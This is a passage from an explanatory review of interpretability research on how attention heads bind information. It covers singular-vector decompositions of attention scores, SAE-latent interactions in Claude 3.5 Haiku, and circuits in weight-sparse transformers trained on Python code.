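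$$\ell_{ts} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_t \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot x_s)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors and $\sigma_i$ the singular values. Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other by definition, and a network's features need not point along them. But Franco and colleagues proved that training aligns them in a simple case. If a head must attend whenever one particular feature is in the query and another is in the key, the trained matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors point along the two features as long as the features are spread evenly over all directions. In a small simulated model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

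Researchers don't know a real language model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of the attention to a token, as they should if alignment holds. They used prompts that mention two people and then repeat one name, so that the model should continue with the other. In Pythia-160M, the heads involved typically needed one to four terms to rebuild the relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. The number of terms fell during training, and it was small for most heads in GPT-2.

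Low rank doesn't explain this sparsity. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, and rotating the singular vectors at random, which leaves the rank and the singular values unchanged, eliminated the sparsity.

The count of one to four terms may be too low, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. Suppose the terms are 3, 2, −1.5 and −1.5, which add up to 2. The first term alone exceeds 2, so the count is one, although all four terms are large. Franco and colleagues also used a measure without this problem:

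$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the terms. It is 1 when all terms are equally large and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. The four terms above score 0.91, so they don't count as sparse. In Pythia this measure also fell during training.

The evidence comes from two small, ordinary models. It doesn't cover attribute binding, because the task only requires detecting which name the text repeats, not matching a person with a country. Running the decomposition on the heads that find the right box would fill this gap. The word signal there has rank 9 or 10, so matching a word might take about ten terms, compared with one to four in the name task. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) had already presented methods for identifying the low-dimensional features that tokens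 carry and that determine where heads attend.

### Pairs of features in a production model

Singular vectors come without labels. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used SAE latents instead, so that researchers can interpret both sides of a comparison. They replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction plus the remaining error and multiplied out the score:

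$$\ell_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; d_i^\top\, \Omega\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with the constant and the errors}$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If 80 latents are active on each token, the sum has 6,400 terms for every head. The method is useful if a few of them are much larger than the rest.

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's released model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one text, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, then starts a sentence about feeling sad that breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model has to supply "Sally". At the first mention, attention heads match first-name latents on "Sally" with title latents on "Aunt" and copy the title information forward, so that "Sally" also carries a latent for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles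 in particular. This resembles a lookback, with the title as the reference.

To check this, the researchers prevented the most important 3 to 10% of heads from matching the latent for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally". The model then predicted generic names for an aunt. They needed fewer than half as many heads for this effect when they froze the attention patterns of the others, which suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending, as the backup heads in LLaMA-7B seem to.

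Two interactions were strong in a text about Aunt Mary Sue that stops after a second "Aunt Mary". "Mary" matched a latent for the token after "Mary", and the latent for names of aunts and uncles matched itself. The cross terms between them were weak, so the comparison had a rank of at least two. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of interaction also contributed.

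The examples come from a model that people used in practice, so the method works outside small networks. It has not yet shown that binding takes only a few terms. Each text has one aunt, so the model never has to choose between two people with the same title. A question about Bob's country does require such a choice, and the choice depends on the difference between two scores:

$$x_t^\top\, \Omega\,\left(x_{\text{Thailand}} - x_{\text{France}}\right)$$

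Kamath and colleagues say that their method explains the scores at single positions, but that explaining the competition between positions requires manual inspection. They also left out the effect of position. If the SAE fails to represent the binding labels, the difference between the two countries will appear mostly in the error terms. Measuring how much of the difference comes from labelled latents would show whether this kind of sparse description covers binding.

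### Networks trained with few weights

All of these methods are ways to find a simple description of a network that wasn't trained to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (with few zero weights) that had the same loss on the training data.

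In one task similar to binding, a program sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later follow `current` with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. Gao and colleagues inspected the circuit and believe it works in two steps.

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token that holds the value, `set()` or `""`.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the name there with the copy beside the value, and copies the type of the value to the last token.

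The variable-type circuit uses four query and key channels and three value channels, where a channel is a single entry of a head's vectors. These channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The channels in the simpler circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark have 41, of which the task uses nine. Gao and colleagues describe the variable-type circuit as only partly interpretable and think it may be hard to understand without examples from the task.

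The circuit shows that a network can compute a binding with few weights, but only in an easy case. The variable has the same name in every example, so the head never has to match a new name. The task also had a version with varying names, but the researchers worked out the circuit by hand only for the fixed-name version. Most of their models had no positional encoding, which probably discouraged retrieval by order, since removing positional encoding from some layers has that effect in larger models.

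The choice of test also affects what a circuit includes. In the version with varying names, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Patching between them would leave the name unchanged and so miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues therefore used average activations instead. Earlier experiments with patching had given better scores but less complete circuits.

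Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, in both training and use, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of frontier models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

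*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined one of these code models weight by weight. A substantial fraction of its nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Findings about single weights in a sparse network are therefore less likely to carry over directly to a dense one.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a dense model to a sparse one trained to imitate it, using bridges, which are learned maps between their activations. They changed a single channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense one. This made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a task about whether a line of code should end in a colon. They did not report a bridge experiment for the variable-type circuit.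 A test of binding would need programs with two variables of different types, and a change in the sparse model that makes the dense model swap their types.
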